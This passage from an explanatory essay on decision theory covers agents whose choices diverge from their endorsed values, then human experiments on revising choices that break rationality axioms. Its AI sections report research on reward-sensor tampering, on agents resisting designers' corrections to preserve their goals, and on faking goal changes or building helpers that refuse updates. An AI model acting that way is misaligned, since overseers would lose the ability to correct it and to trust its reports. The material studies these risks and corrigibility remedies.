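The agent can expect its credence to change, but not to rise or fall on average. An honest inquiry into H1 satisfies the condition because it has a 60% chance of raising the credence in H1 to 1 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0, for an average of 0.6. An inquiry certain to support H1 would break the condition if the agent believed the result. An agent that meets the condition knows that such an inquiry is uninformative, so its credence stays at 0.6 and it still picks B.

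This condition isn't quite enough, because news can combine facts about values with facts about the world. Suppose Armstrong's agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are the easy option. It plans to make three of whichever is easy, which it values at 1.5. A reliable source offers to reveal whether the right option is the easy one or the hard one. If the agent can predict that the answer will be "hard", it will refuse to listen, because it would then make one of the hard option instead of three of the easy one. Listening would still leave cake and death equally likely to be right, so the agent hasn't broken the condition. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are easy to make. An agent that can predict the source's answer must then already believe that answer. He concedes that it isn't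 clear how to build such an agent, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

His second remedy is to compensate the agent for changes in its values. When it switches from utility function u to v, it adds a constant to v. The constant is the utility it would have expected from keeping u, minus the utility it expects from v. In our example, the agent expects 6.8 before the inquiry. Afterward it expects 10 − 10 + 6.8 = 6.8 if it comes to believe H1 and 8 − 8 + 6.8 = 6.8 if it comes to believe H2, so it has nothing to gain from steering the inquiry.

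However, the agent gains nothing from an honest inquiry, so it won't give up anything for information that is worth 2.4. Its designers would have to give it a separate wish to learn. Armstrong also notes that such an agent would sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain by its present values.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead restricts what the agent may do. The agent learns its utility function from a reward signal that it could tamper with. In one example, a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1 and 1/3 to one that values losing at 1. Both value a neutral position at 0. The program can lose on purpose and alter its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function fits that report, so the program becomes certain that the second function is correct and values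 the loss at 1.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a rule that the program may take an action only if two predictions of the reward signal agree. One comes from the program's model of the world, which accounts for any tampering with the sensor, and the other comes from its beliefs about its utility function. If the program loses and alters the sensor, a reward of 1 is certain under the first prediction but has a probability of only 1/3 under the second, so the rule forbids altering it. Everitt and Hutter prove that a program that obeys the rule values each result by its present beliefs. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position. The rule would also exclude an inquiry certain to support H1, since the agent's own beliefs give that result a probability of 0.6.

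The proof covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor, and designers would need a way to ensure this.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues argue that the best protection is to make the agent's goal depend on something it can't influence. An agent told to pursue the goal that will be in an envelope in an hour can write that goal itself. Doing so achieves nothing if we instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had we never switched it on. In the grid experiments, they defined the correct career as the one the mother would recommend if asked. The agent that could predict her recommendation then went straight to the money.

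They also show that keeping the average belief fixed isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, but it prefers to swap because losing at chess is easier than winning.

All these remedies are harder to apply if there is no fact about an agent's values apart from what its reflection produces. The weight Noor ends up giving to health, for example, may depend on whether she starts on the hospital ward or at the theatre. If either result would count as her values, she chooses her values by choosing the order, like the child deciding which parent to ask. She could commit to one order in advance, but her present values would influence which order she picked.

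### An agent divided against itself

London and Mohseni cite John Dewey and James Tufts, who in 1936 distinguished weakness of will from uncertainty about how to reconcile one's values. Someone who is uncertain needs to reflect. Tomas's problem is weakness of will, since he thinks he shouldn't smoke but does anyway. Finding out what he will do can still change his behaviour if the part of him that disapproves of smoking controls some of his choices.

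Suppose Tomas follows his endorsed function v in the morning and u in the evening. On v, an evening without smoking is worth 1 and an evening with smoking is worth 0. Before work, he can give his cigarettes to a colleague until the next day, but this embarrasses him, which lowers the value of an evening without smoking to 0.8. If he is 90% sure that he won't smoke, keeping the cigarettes has an expected value of 0.9, so he keeps them. After a month of writing down what he does, he accepts that he will always smoke if he keeps them. Keeping them is now worth 0, so he gives them to his colleague.

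As with the clip machine, the discovery has changed his forecast of what he will do but not how he ranks his options. In the morning he still prefers to go without cigarettes, and in the evening he still prefers to smoke. The discovery could also help him smoke, because once he expects to give his cigarettes away each morning, he may hide a spare packet the evening before.

If the outcomes are just smoking and going without, his choices as a whole don't satisfy the axioms, because his ranking of them reverses between morning and evening. If he pays his colleague $5 to take the cigarettes and then $10 to give them back, he has spent $15 to smoke when he could have done so for free.

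Treating "going without after giving the cigarettes away" as a separate outcome would reconcile only some of Tomas's choices. If he ranks it above smoking, and smoking above going without with a packet in his pocket, one utility function explains why he gives the cigarettes away and why he smokes when he has them. But it can't explain why he would pay to get them back. If the colleague has gone home by the evening, Tomas never faces that choice and looks consistent, but a VNM utility function still has to cover it.

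An agent with two conflicting functions could satisfy the axioms by always maximising a fixed weighted average of them. This doesn't help Tomas, because v = 1 − u. If u has a weight of λ, the average is

λu + (1 − λ)(1 − u) = (2λ − 1)u + (1 − λ).

When λ is above 1/2, this ranks lotteries exactly as u does, and when λ is below 1/2, exactly as v does. At 1/2, he is indifferent between all lotteries. So he can be consistent only if he always follows the same one of the two functions or has no preferences at all. The housing charity has more room for compromise, because the directors and the software presumably both prefer a let flat to an empty one.

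Many divided agents will therefore have no single VNM utility function to compare with their endorsed one. London and Mohseni mention that the philosopher Isaac Levi reached a similar conclusion. On his theory, people who can't settle how to weigh their values can choose rationally in ways that don't fit any utility function. Tomas's evening choices do fit one, so we can still compare it with the one he endorses. The two still differ on the evenings when his colleague has the cigarettes.

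### Asking the agent

When an agent is asked whether a discovery has changed what it wants, its answer is also a choice, and its VNM utility function covers that choice like any other. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which fits utility functions to the preferences of language models, relies mainly on preferences that an agent states when asked, which it distinguishes from those that researchers infer from the agent's choices.

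Suppose a supplier offers the clip machine enough wire to make ten clips immediately if it says that it values staples. The machine says so both before and after the engineer corrects its description of itself, because each time the answer gets it ten more clips. If the supplier had wanted it to say "clips" instead, it would have done so both times, although it would have believed it was lying the first time.

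Tomas may also have reasons to say he wishes he didn't smoke, such as pleasing his doctor. His words are better evidence when he has nothing to gain from them, and better still when he hands over his cigarettes even though it embarrasses him.

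## Would the agent rewrite itself to close the gap?

The clip machine ranks outcomes by the number of clips they contain. When it learned this, it concluded that staples are better. Suppose it can now edit its own code to rank outcomes by the number of staples instead. It expects to make 100 clips and no staples tomorrow if it leaves its code alone, or 5 clips and 100 staples if it makes the edit.

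The machine chooses the option that yields more clips, so it leaves its code alone, which yields 100, rather than rewriting it, which yields 5. Its opinion of staples doesn't affect the choice.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2009) argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would protect its goals in this way. A change of goals affects everything a system does afterwards. A book-loving agent that acquired the goal of burning books would work against what it used to want. The best-known illustration is about Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. In *Preference stability*, he refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he expects that he would then kill people, and he judges that outcome by his current values.

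Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill because his present preferences rank the result low. He also approves of those preferences, which makes his refusal look like integrity, but the argument doesn't depend on his approval. Someone who liked killing and wished he didn't would also refuse a pill that made him gentle, if he chose pills by the same preferences he used to choose everything else.

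### Which function judges the rewrite?

If the machine's opinions controlled the editor, it would compare 100 staples with none and make the edit. Its ranking would then match the values it endorses.

The machine can also close the gap by changing its opinions to match its clip ranking. Suppose the clip ranking controls the editor today, but there is a 10% chance that an engineer will soon hand control to the machine's opinions. If the machine leaves those opinions alone, it can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5 clips. If it can make itself think that clips are better by giving up 3 clips, it can expect 97, so it makes the change. If the new opinion survives reflection, the gap has closed without any change to what the machine makes. If its opinions could never affect production, it wouldn't give up even one clip to change them, and the gap would stay open.

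An agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can't easily let the values it endorses decide whether it edits itself, because its VNM utility function also covers that choice. Suppose the machine edits itself to get the 100 staples, but picks the clips whenever it can choose directly between the same two results. Its choices then rank the same outcomes in opposite orders, so no utility function for clips and staples fits them. A consistent agent that forecasts accurately and cares only about what gets made therefore won't replace its ranking just because it disapproves of that ranking.

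Any perfectly consistent agent who wants to change their utility function may have misidentified it, but Tomas, the smoker, is not consistent. He follows v in the morning and u in the evening, so he would take a pill to end his craving if someone offered it before work, but refuse it after dinner.

Consistent agents can also care about their own preferences. One version of Tomas had a single utility function that made him both smoke and want to lose the craving, so he would take the pill even after dinner. Omohundro mentions a stranger system, whose utility is the total time that its stored utility function equals zero. It does best by rewriting that function. He thinks nobody is likely to want such a system, but people often wish for different preferences.

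All this assumes that the machine knows how it ranks outcomes. Omohundro expects systems to want to clarify their goals before they modify themselves, since designers may have buried those goals in a complicated algorithm. If the machine makes a mistake at this stage, it may install the wrong goal.

Suppose the machine ranks outcomes by clips but still believes that it ranks them by staples. It therefore expects its unedited self to make 100 staples and 5 clips tomorrow, when it would actually make 100 clips. An engineer offers a rewrite that states the staple goal explicitly and runs a little faster, for 110 staples and 6 clips. The machine accepts because it prefers 6 clips to 5. Had it known its real ranking, it would have protected its clips by asking for an explicit clip goal instead. If it endorses staples, the rewrite closes the gap between its ranking and its values, so an unknown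 gap can be easier to close than a known one.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the goal-preservation argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, the agent does two things at each step t. It acts on the world, and it selects the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Let uₜ be its current utility function, π the policy it is now following and πₜ₊₁ the policy it will really follow after the edit. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Each kind of agent maximises the expected value of a different sum:

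- A hedonistic agent maximises uₜ₊₁ + γV(π). It scores results by the utility function it will have after the edit. The definition assumes that the present policy will go on choosing, but the result below also holds if the edited policy chooses.
- An ignorant agent maximises uₜ + γV(π). It scores results by its current utility function and predicts that its present policy will go on choosing, whatever edits it makes.
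- A realistic agent maximises uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁). It scores results by its current utility function and predicts that the edited policy will choose.

V is the value of the remaining steps, calculated by the same rule. Suppose a chess program receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move, and its utility is the latest reward. Through a bug in the interface, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It expects to average 0.6 per move if it plays properly, and γ is 0.9, so playing on is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it makes the edit, its utility will no longer depend on how it plays, and its rewards will fall to 0.1 per move from the next move on.

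| Kind of agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic program counts 1 for every move, which adds up to 10. The ignorant program predicts that it will play just as well after the edit. The realistic program counts 0.6 for the current move and 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 for the rest.

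Everitt and colleagues prove that always making an edit like this one is optimal for a hedonistic agent. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function, and may be hard to stop. An ignorant agent is indifferent between edits, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent may rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but whatever policy it adopts, its actions will be optimal by its original utility function in the situations that actually arise.

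Hibbard had already proved a version of the last result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). His agent picks an action and a next policy together, and he shows that it always keeps its current policy. If a switch were strictly better after some history, it would also have to be strictly better after at least one possible next observation, because a policy's value is an average over those observations. But the original policy already picks the best action and successor policy at that point, so no switch can be strictly better.

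Hibbard assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can't read or alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop the last assumption. They point out that under that assumption, Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, which avoid harmful edits only because they keep their current policy in a tie.

Nothing in these models represents what the agent endorses. A realistic clip machine keeps making clips whether or not it endorses making them. A hedonistic one would replace its utility function with one that any outcome satisfies, so it would abandon clips but have no reason to make staples either. An ignorant one might close or widen the gap by accident.

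Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that realistic agents cause problems of their own. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns values may edit itself to stop learning. The proof also doesn't rule out that the realistic chess program will tamper with the software that reports its rewards, since its original utility function counts those rewards.

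### What small mistakes can do

These results assume that the agent always finds the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short. If an agent's choices can be worse than the best by up to ε, then by step t its edits may have cost it as much as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

of the value it could still have obtained. The loss can grow exponentially because discounting makes distant damage look small. At γ = 0.9, losing all 10 units of future value 66 steps from now counts as a loss of less than 0.01 today. An agent that overlooks differences of 0.01 might therefore accept an edit that ruins it at step 67.

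An agent that optimises perfectly for a slightly wrong utility function is much safer. If the function is never off by more than ε at any step, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, and the loss doesn't grow as it edits itself. Tětek and colleagues find that slightly wrong beliefs and discount factors also cause only limited losses. So a perfect optimiser whose utility function is close to the one it endorses won't make matters much worse by editing itself, but a slightly imperfect optimiser that starts with no gap could create a large one. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate.

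### Choosing a successor

The arguments so far are about whether an agent with a utility function would keep it. The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* instead assumes that an agent would keep its way of choosing, and proves that it must have a utility function.

The retiring leader of an organisation has to appoint a successor. The leader knows what each candidate would do in every scenario the successor might face. A random draw, independent of the appointment, will decide which scenario arises. A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action the successor could take. The leader's own choice between candidates has the same form, because each candidate leads to an overall lottery over outcomes.

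The theorem has two axioms.

- Consequentialism: the leader's choice depends only on the list of lotteries on offer. If the leader randomises, the list must fix the probabilities. This is a weak condition, which even an agent that always takes the first option satisfies.
- Reflective stability: suppose some candidate would produce the same lottery over outcomes as the leader in every scenario. The leader's appointment must then lead to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

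For any finite set of outcomes, the leader satisfies both axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility.

An example shows how the proof works. Joe takes whichever snack the cafeteria displays more prominently. We list that snack first, so Joe always takes the first option. He has to appoint someone to pick his snacks.

In one set-up, a coin toss decides whether cake or fruit comes first. The first candidate would act as Joe does, which gives an even chance of cake or fruit. The second would always take cake. In the other set-up, cake comes first after heads, and only cake is available after tails. The first candidate would take fruit whenever possible, which again gives an even chance of cake or fruit. The second would act as Joe does and always get cake.

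| | First candidate leads to | Second candidate leads to | Candidate who acts like Joe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails puts fruit first | Even chance of cake or fruit | Cake | First |
| Tails leaves only cake | Even chance of cake or fruit | Cake | Second |

Joe sees the same two lotteries in the same order in both set-ups, so by consequentialism he must make the same choice in both. But stability requires him to choose the first candidate in one set-up and the second in the other, so he can't satisfy both axioms.

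In the general proof, each lottery is a point in space whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes. In each scenario, we draw an arrow from the point the leader would choose to every other point the leader could have reached. Joe has an arrow from cake to fruit in one scenario and an arrow from fruit to cake in another. If two arrows point in opposite directions, we can build a pair of set-ups like the ones above, so a stable leader never has such arrows.

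The post next shows that the arrows form a convex set, meaning that anything between two arrows is also an arrow. The reversed arrows form a second convex set that doesn't overlap with the first. A standard theorem of geometry says that a flat boundary through zero separates the two sets. In each scenario, the leader therefore chooses a point as far as possible in one fixed direction, away from the arrows. If the numbers u₁, …, uₙ describe that direction, how far a lottery lies along it is proportional to p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ, which is the lottery's expected utility when the numbers are the utilities of the outcomes.

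If some arrows lie on the boundary, the leader has a tie to break. The same argument then gives a second direction that breaks the tie, and a third if necessary. Strictly speaking, an agent that breaks ties this way violates the continuity axiom, so its first utility function fits its choices except in ties.

The converse is easier to show. A plan's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities across scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. A candidate that does the best thing in every scenario, as an expected utility maximiser would, therefore gives the best result overall.

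The second rescue planner, who values a 50% chance of an improvement at only a quarter of the improvement's full value, isn't reflectively stable. Before the storm, she would appoint someone who would send the boat to the south coast if the storm hit there, even though she herself would send the helicopter once it had.

The consequentialism axiom excludes many agents. For example, an agent that refuses options worse than ones it has already turned down, as in Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences, doesn't choose based only on the options currently available. The post also concedes that people seldom pick successors and clearly don't maximise expected utility. It suggests that choosing a thought may resemble choosing which agent to be a moment later, but acknowledges that people can have preferences about the thoughts themselves.

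### Stability without approval

Both axioms are about what the leader does. A leader that satisfies them has a VNM utility function, apart from ties, but may not know what it is or approve of it. The clip machine would appoint another clip maker even though it thinks staples are better. If the housing charity's software could choose its replacement by the same scores, it would choose a program that favoured the same tenants, against the directors' wishes.

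Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* argues from the fact that Gandhi and a paperclip maximiser would each preserve their own goals. It concludes that an AI that improves itself can be expected to correct a poor grasp of physics, because understanding physics better helps with almost any goal, but that it has no similar reason to correct a goal its designers got wrong. So if an agent keeps its utility function through many rewrites, that isn't a sign that the function is right, or even that the agent thinks so.

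Stability also requires more than a willingness to stay the same. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. This one accepts any plan expected to produce at least 50 clips. It would approve of building another satisficer that would produce 60, so it is reflectively consistent. But it would also approve of building a maximiser that would produce 100. It isn't reflectively stable, because a stable agent would build only successors that decide as it does.

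A satisficer might therefore close its gap without lowering its standards. If the machine accepted any plan expected to produce at least 5 clips, both the staple rewrite and its present code would be good enough. It could then choose between them based on its opinions.

### Changing goals to influence others

The theorems about goal preservation and stability don't cover agents that respond to each other's goals. Hibbard assumes the environment has no access to the agent's program, and in the succession set-up, nobody changes the scenarios in response to the choice of successor. Without these restrictions, an agent can have good reasons to change its utility function.

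*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that hold in most cases where an agent would rewrite its utility function. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition can hold when others respond to the agent's utility function. Suppose Alice can give the clip machine enough wire for 50 clips, and the machine promises her 10 of them in return. Once it had the wire, the machine would break its promise, because keeping it would leave the machine with 40 clips instead of 50. Alice can see this by reading its code, so she gives it nothing. If the machine rewrites itself to dislike breaking a promise more than losing 10 clips, she hands over the wire and it ends up with 40. It couldn't get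 this result by keeping its old function and intending to act as the new one would require, because Alice is responding to the function in its code.

Miller and colleagues give other examples. An agent that has to agree with someone on how to split $100 might make itself hate getting less than $80, but if both agents did this, they would get nothing. An agent that couldn't bear to pay blackmailers would be a bad target for them. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself loathe green paperclips, so that anyone who wanted to hurt it would make green paperclips. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed.

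Such bargains can narrow the gap for reasons unrelated to endorsement. Suppose a stationer will give the clip machine extra wire if it adopts a ranking under which it would make 150 clips and 150 staples. The machine agrees because its present ranking puts 150 clips above the 100 it would otherwise make. It now gives staples some weight, as it thinks it should, but it would have accepted equally good terms from someone who wanted nails.

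An agent can also create a gap on purpose. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might deter attacks by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and showing the function to its enemies. Suppose a machine ranks outcomes by clips and endorses doing so. A rival has a 50% chance of launching an attack that would destroy 100 clips. If the machine commits itself to revenge that would use up another 20, the chance of an attack falls to 5%. Its expected loss drops from 50 clips to 0.05 × 120 = 6, so the edit is worth making by its own values. But if the rival attacks anyway, the new utility function will make the machine use up 20 clips on revenge that it still considers a waste.

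A series of such changes can end badly. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to each product. Then a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared function, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of all the paperclips, so they give in. The paperclip maximiser has voluntarily adopted the opposite of its original goal, although each change was an improvement according to the utility function it had at the time.

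The agent could have avoided this by choosing a second utility function that ruled out any further change that was worse by the first. But it might then have lost the alliance, because partners have less reason to trust a change if the old goal can still block later ones. They may also suspect that the agent has faked the change, or hidden a program that will restore its old goal later, because an agent gains most when others believe in a change that never happened.

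### Goals that permit a rewrite

Designers who might have given an agent the wrong goals want it to let them change those goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for goals that give an agent no incentive to protect them from updates sent through an approved channel. An agent could accept updates itself but build a helper that refuses them, so a goal counts as recursively corrigible only if any other agents it motivates the agent to build also have recursively corrigible goals.

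Designers also don't want an agent to seek changes to its goal, as the clip machine did when the stationer made its offer. The paper's test for this is to cap the value of a result with a changed goal at what it would have been with the goal preserved, and see whether the set of best actions changes. The stationer's offer is worth 150 clips to the machine, against 100 if it keeps its goal. With the cap, both are worth 100, so keeping the goal is now also a best action. This change shows that the machine's goal gave it an incentive to tamper.

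A clip machine whose goal passed both tests wouldn't close its own gap, but it would let an engineer close it. The engineer would then decide whether to do so, and may disagree with the machine about how much staples matter.

An agent can also become harder to correct without changing its goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses self-edits that improve an agent's expected performance but damage its ability to learn later. For instance, an agent might expand the range of hypotheses it can represent so far that it can no longer generalize from a limited number of corrections. If the clip machine did this to make a few more clips, an engineer's later lessons about the value of staples might not carry over to new situations.

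No one has shown how far the theorems apply to AI systems built from language models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes goal-preservation results like those of Everitt and colleagues as conditional results about idealised agents. It cites evidence that alignment can shift over a short series of updates, and treats longer series as an open question. It also warns that when an update changes the mechanism that selects later updates, earlier guarantees need rechecking. For example, if the clip machine accepted a faster editor without noticing that it compared staples instead of clips, the new editor would approve the next rewrite by a standard the old one would have rejected.

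## What happens in experiments when choices are set against considered or reported values?

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais put his choice problems to Leonard Savage. Savage gave the popular pair of answers, which his own theory of rational choice ruled out. On reflection he changed one of them, and in a 1954 book he wrote that he had corrected an error.

The 100 numbered tickets described earlier illustrate his reasoning. In each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under either option, so they give no reason to prefer one. The other 34 tickets offer the same two sets of payoffs in both choices. Anyone who takes the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2500 in the second has treated those 34 tickets differently.

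This argument doesn't determine which answer to change. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0 and $2500 a utility of 1. Taking the cautious option both times is consistent with any utility for $2400 above 0.33/0.34, or about 0.97, and taking the bolder option both times is consistent with any utility below that. Savage kept his cautious first answer and changed his second to the cautious option too.

He had approved of an axiom, and then of a particular pair of choices. Neither amounts to approving of a whole utility function that we could compare with his VNM function. Before he changed his mind, he had no VNM function, since no utilities fit his first answers. He was also defending his own theory, so his revision is weak evidence of what other people would do.

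### Arguing with people about their choices

Later researchers tried the same thing on people with no theory to defend. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions likely to make them violate several axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) report in *When Choices Are Mistakes* that he then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, read his results as an early sign that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. But they criticise the early studies for small samples, weak or absent financial incentives, and revisions that the experimenter sometimes guided. Someone who changes an answer while talking to an expert may have recognised a mistake or may just be deferring to the expert.

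In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people would stand by a pair of choices after reading an argument against them. Their 29 participants answered versions of Allais's problem with hypothetical money. People whose answers broke Savage's principle then read an argument for obeying it, and people whose answers obeyed it read an argument for Allais's pattern. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle remained the most common response.

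Bayle and colleagues note that two larger studies have since confirmed the result. In the first, 147 people in Germany made choices for real money. At the start, 60 broke the principle and 87 obeyed it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it. After reading Allais's argument, 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it. The number who broke the principle therefore went from 60 to 61, although 65 people had switched.

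Those switches probably didn't all reveal what people had valued all along. Some people may have had no settled view and adopted the last one they read. But they weren't simply obeying the experimenter, because 53% of those who read Savage's argument switched, compared with only 38% of those who read Allais's. The content mattered too, since most people who had broken the principle in the opposite direction to Allais's pattern, which is hard to justify, stopped doing so. By the end, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern.

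Of the 147 people, 54 obeyed the principle throughout and 28 broke it throughout. These 82 have the best claim to a considered view, although some may have ignored the argument or not understood it.

### Choosing the axiom before the lottery

Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people no arguments and instead asked them to commit to axioms in advance. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, earned about $14 each for a three-part, hour-long experiment.

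In the first part, each person considered 18 rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Six were axioms, including transitivity, independence, dominance and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under dominance, people take a lottery if it gives a better chance of winning at least a target amount, whatever that target is. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, someone who picks a lottery from three options must still pick it when one of the other two is removed. Six more rules were the opposites of the axioms, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A". The last six were meaningless fillers.

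For each rule, people decided whether to have it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. Their decisions could affect their pay. If the transitivity rule was selected for payment, someone who had adopted it and then picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C.

In the second part, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the axioms. In the third part, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the lotteries they had picked. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or change nothing.

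Participants adopted the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. But adopting an axiom didn't make them better at following it. People who had adopted an axiom broke it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The table shows what people did when they saw the conflicts. It includes a second experiment, with 500 people online, that tested only independence and its opposite.

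| Rule adopted and then broken | Conflicts | Left both alone | Dropped the rule | Changed lotteries to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Six opposites, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
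| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both or ended up with lotteries that still broke the rule.

The first part tests whether people approve of an axiom as a general rule, and the third tests whether they approve of particular choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that someone wouldn't maintain after understanding what the axiom and their own choices imply. They therefore count 47% of violations as mistaken lottery choices, because people changed those choices to fit the axiom, and 13% as mistaken choices of axiom, because people dropped the axiom instead.

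Their design addresses several rival explanations. If people adopted rules to please the experimenter or to avoid the effort of choosing, they should have adopted the opposite rules too. A wish to look consistent doesn't explain why people usually changed their lottery choices instead of dropping the axiom, since either would have removed the conflict. Nobody argued for the axioms, although the screen explained how each choice differed from the one the axiom required.

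Effort is harder to rule out as a reason people left conflicts unresolved. When people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they adopted more axioms and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise their choices for a given axiom and 65% the last time, so some of them probably stood by a contradiction only because they were tired.

The evidence is weakest for independence, an axiom that every VNM utility function requires and that common choices in Allais's problem violate. In the online experiment, people adopted independence far more often than its opposite, by 75% to 25%. But once they had adopted a rule, they changed their lottery choices to fit it exactly as often whether it was independence or its opposite, so their revisions are no evidence that they gave independence more weight.

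The online experiment also included a test in which the quick, intuitive answer is usually wrong. High scorers were less likely than low scorers to favour independence when it conflicted with their lottery choices, whereas we might expect the reverse if reflection leads people to accept the axiom. High scorers changed their choices in 27% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 30%, compared with 36% and 17% for low scorers. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, while people who dropped the axiom took 41 seconds.

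Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that fast answers could show a strong preference for the axiom, or that people may use a rule to settle difficult choices. One participant remarked that the lotteries that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest to choose between. Someone like that might welcome a rule for deciding without having discovered that their first answer was wrong.

### Do the results hold for every axiom?

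Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data. The original comparison had treated all choices as separate observations, although many came from the same people, and had given more weight to axioms with more lotteries. Dominance alone accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts. After correcting for these problems as far as they could, they still found that people adopted the axioms much more often than their opposites, and that adopting an axiom didn't lead people to follow it.

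The result about revisions changed. For only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, were people clearly more willing to correct choices that violated the axiom than choices that violated its opposite. For the other four, the difference could have been due to chance. Some of those comparisons included too few people to reveal much, since only 5% had adopted the opposite of one of the axioms. But the larger online sample for independence gave a similar result.

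Bayle and colleagues then ran a new, preregistered online experiment in March 2025 with 451 people in the United States, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This time 78% of people adopted the axiom, but 51% also adopted its opposite. The rate of violation was again almost the same with and without the axiom, at 18% and 19%. People who had adopted a rule and broken it corrected, on average, 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite.

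This confirms the original finding for one axiom, but it also shows that endorsing a rule in the abstract can mean little. Half the participants agreed to let a rule reverse their choice between two lotteries whenever a third was taken away. At least some of them must have misunderstood the rule or paid little attention to it. Even with the sensible axiom, people left most of their violations uncorrected.

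People rarely correct their violations of independence. Bayle and colleagues say these violations are better understood as a rejection of the axiom, but they also suggest that people may not recognise the violations because the axiom is complicated. Someone who rejects independence after understanding it has no endorsed utility function, like Noor when she preferred a coin toss to either of its prizes. Someone who doesn't see the violation might endorse a utility function and fail to follow it. Neither would change their lottery choices, so we can't distinguish them from the experiment's results.

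### Reconsidering choices about retirement

One way to reduce complexity is to break the independence axiom into simpler parts. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did this with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The outcomes were amounts they could spend each year from age 65. The only probabilities were 50% and 25%, and the students had some basic training in probability.

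Each student chose between the same investments several times, with the options presented in different ways. One screen might show a risk in two stages, like a coin toss that leads to a second coin toss, while another would show the resulting chances in a single step. Of the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 26.1% initially answered this pair of questions inconsistently.

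When a student answered two questions differently, the next screen showed both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both or differently. The student could then change one answer, both or neither. Students whose choices were circular could rank the options or decline to. By the end of the second session, inconsistent answers had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular choices from 38.1% to 5.3%.

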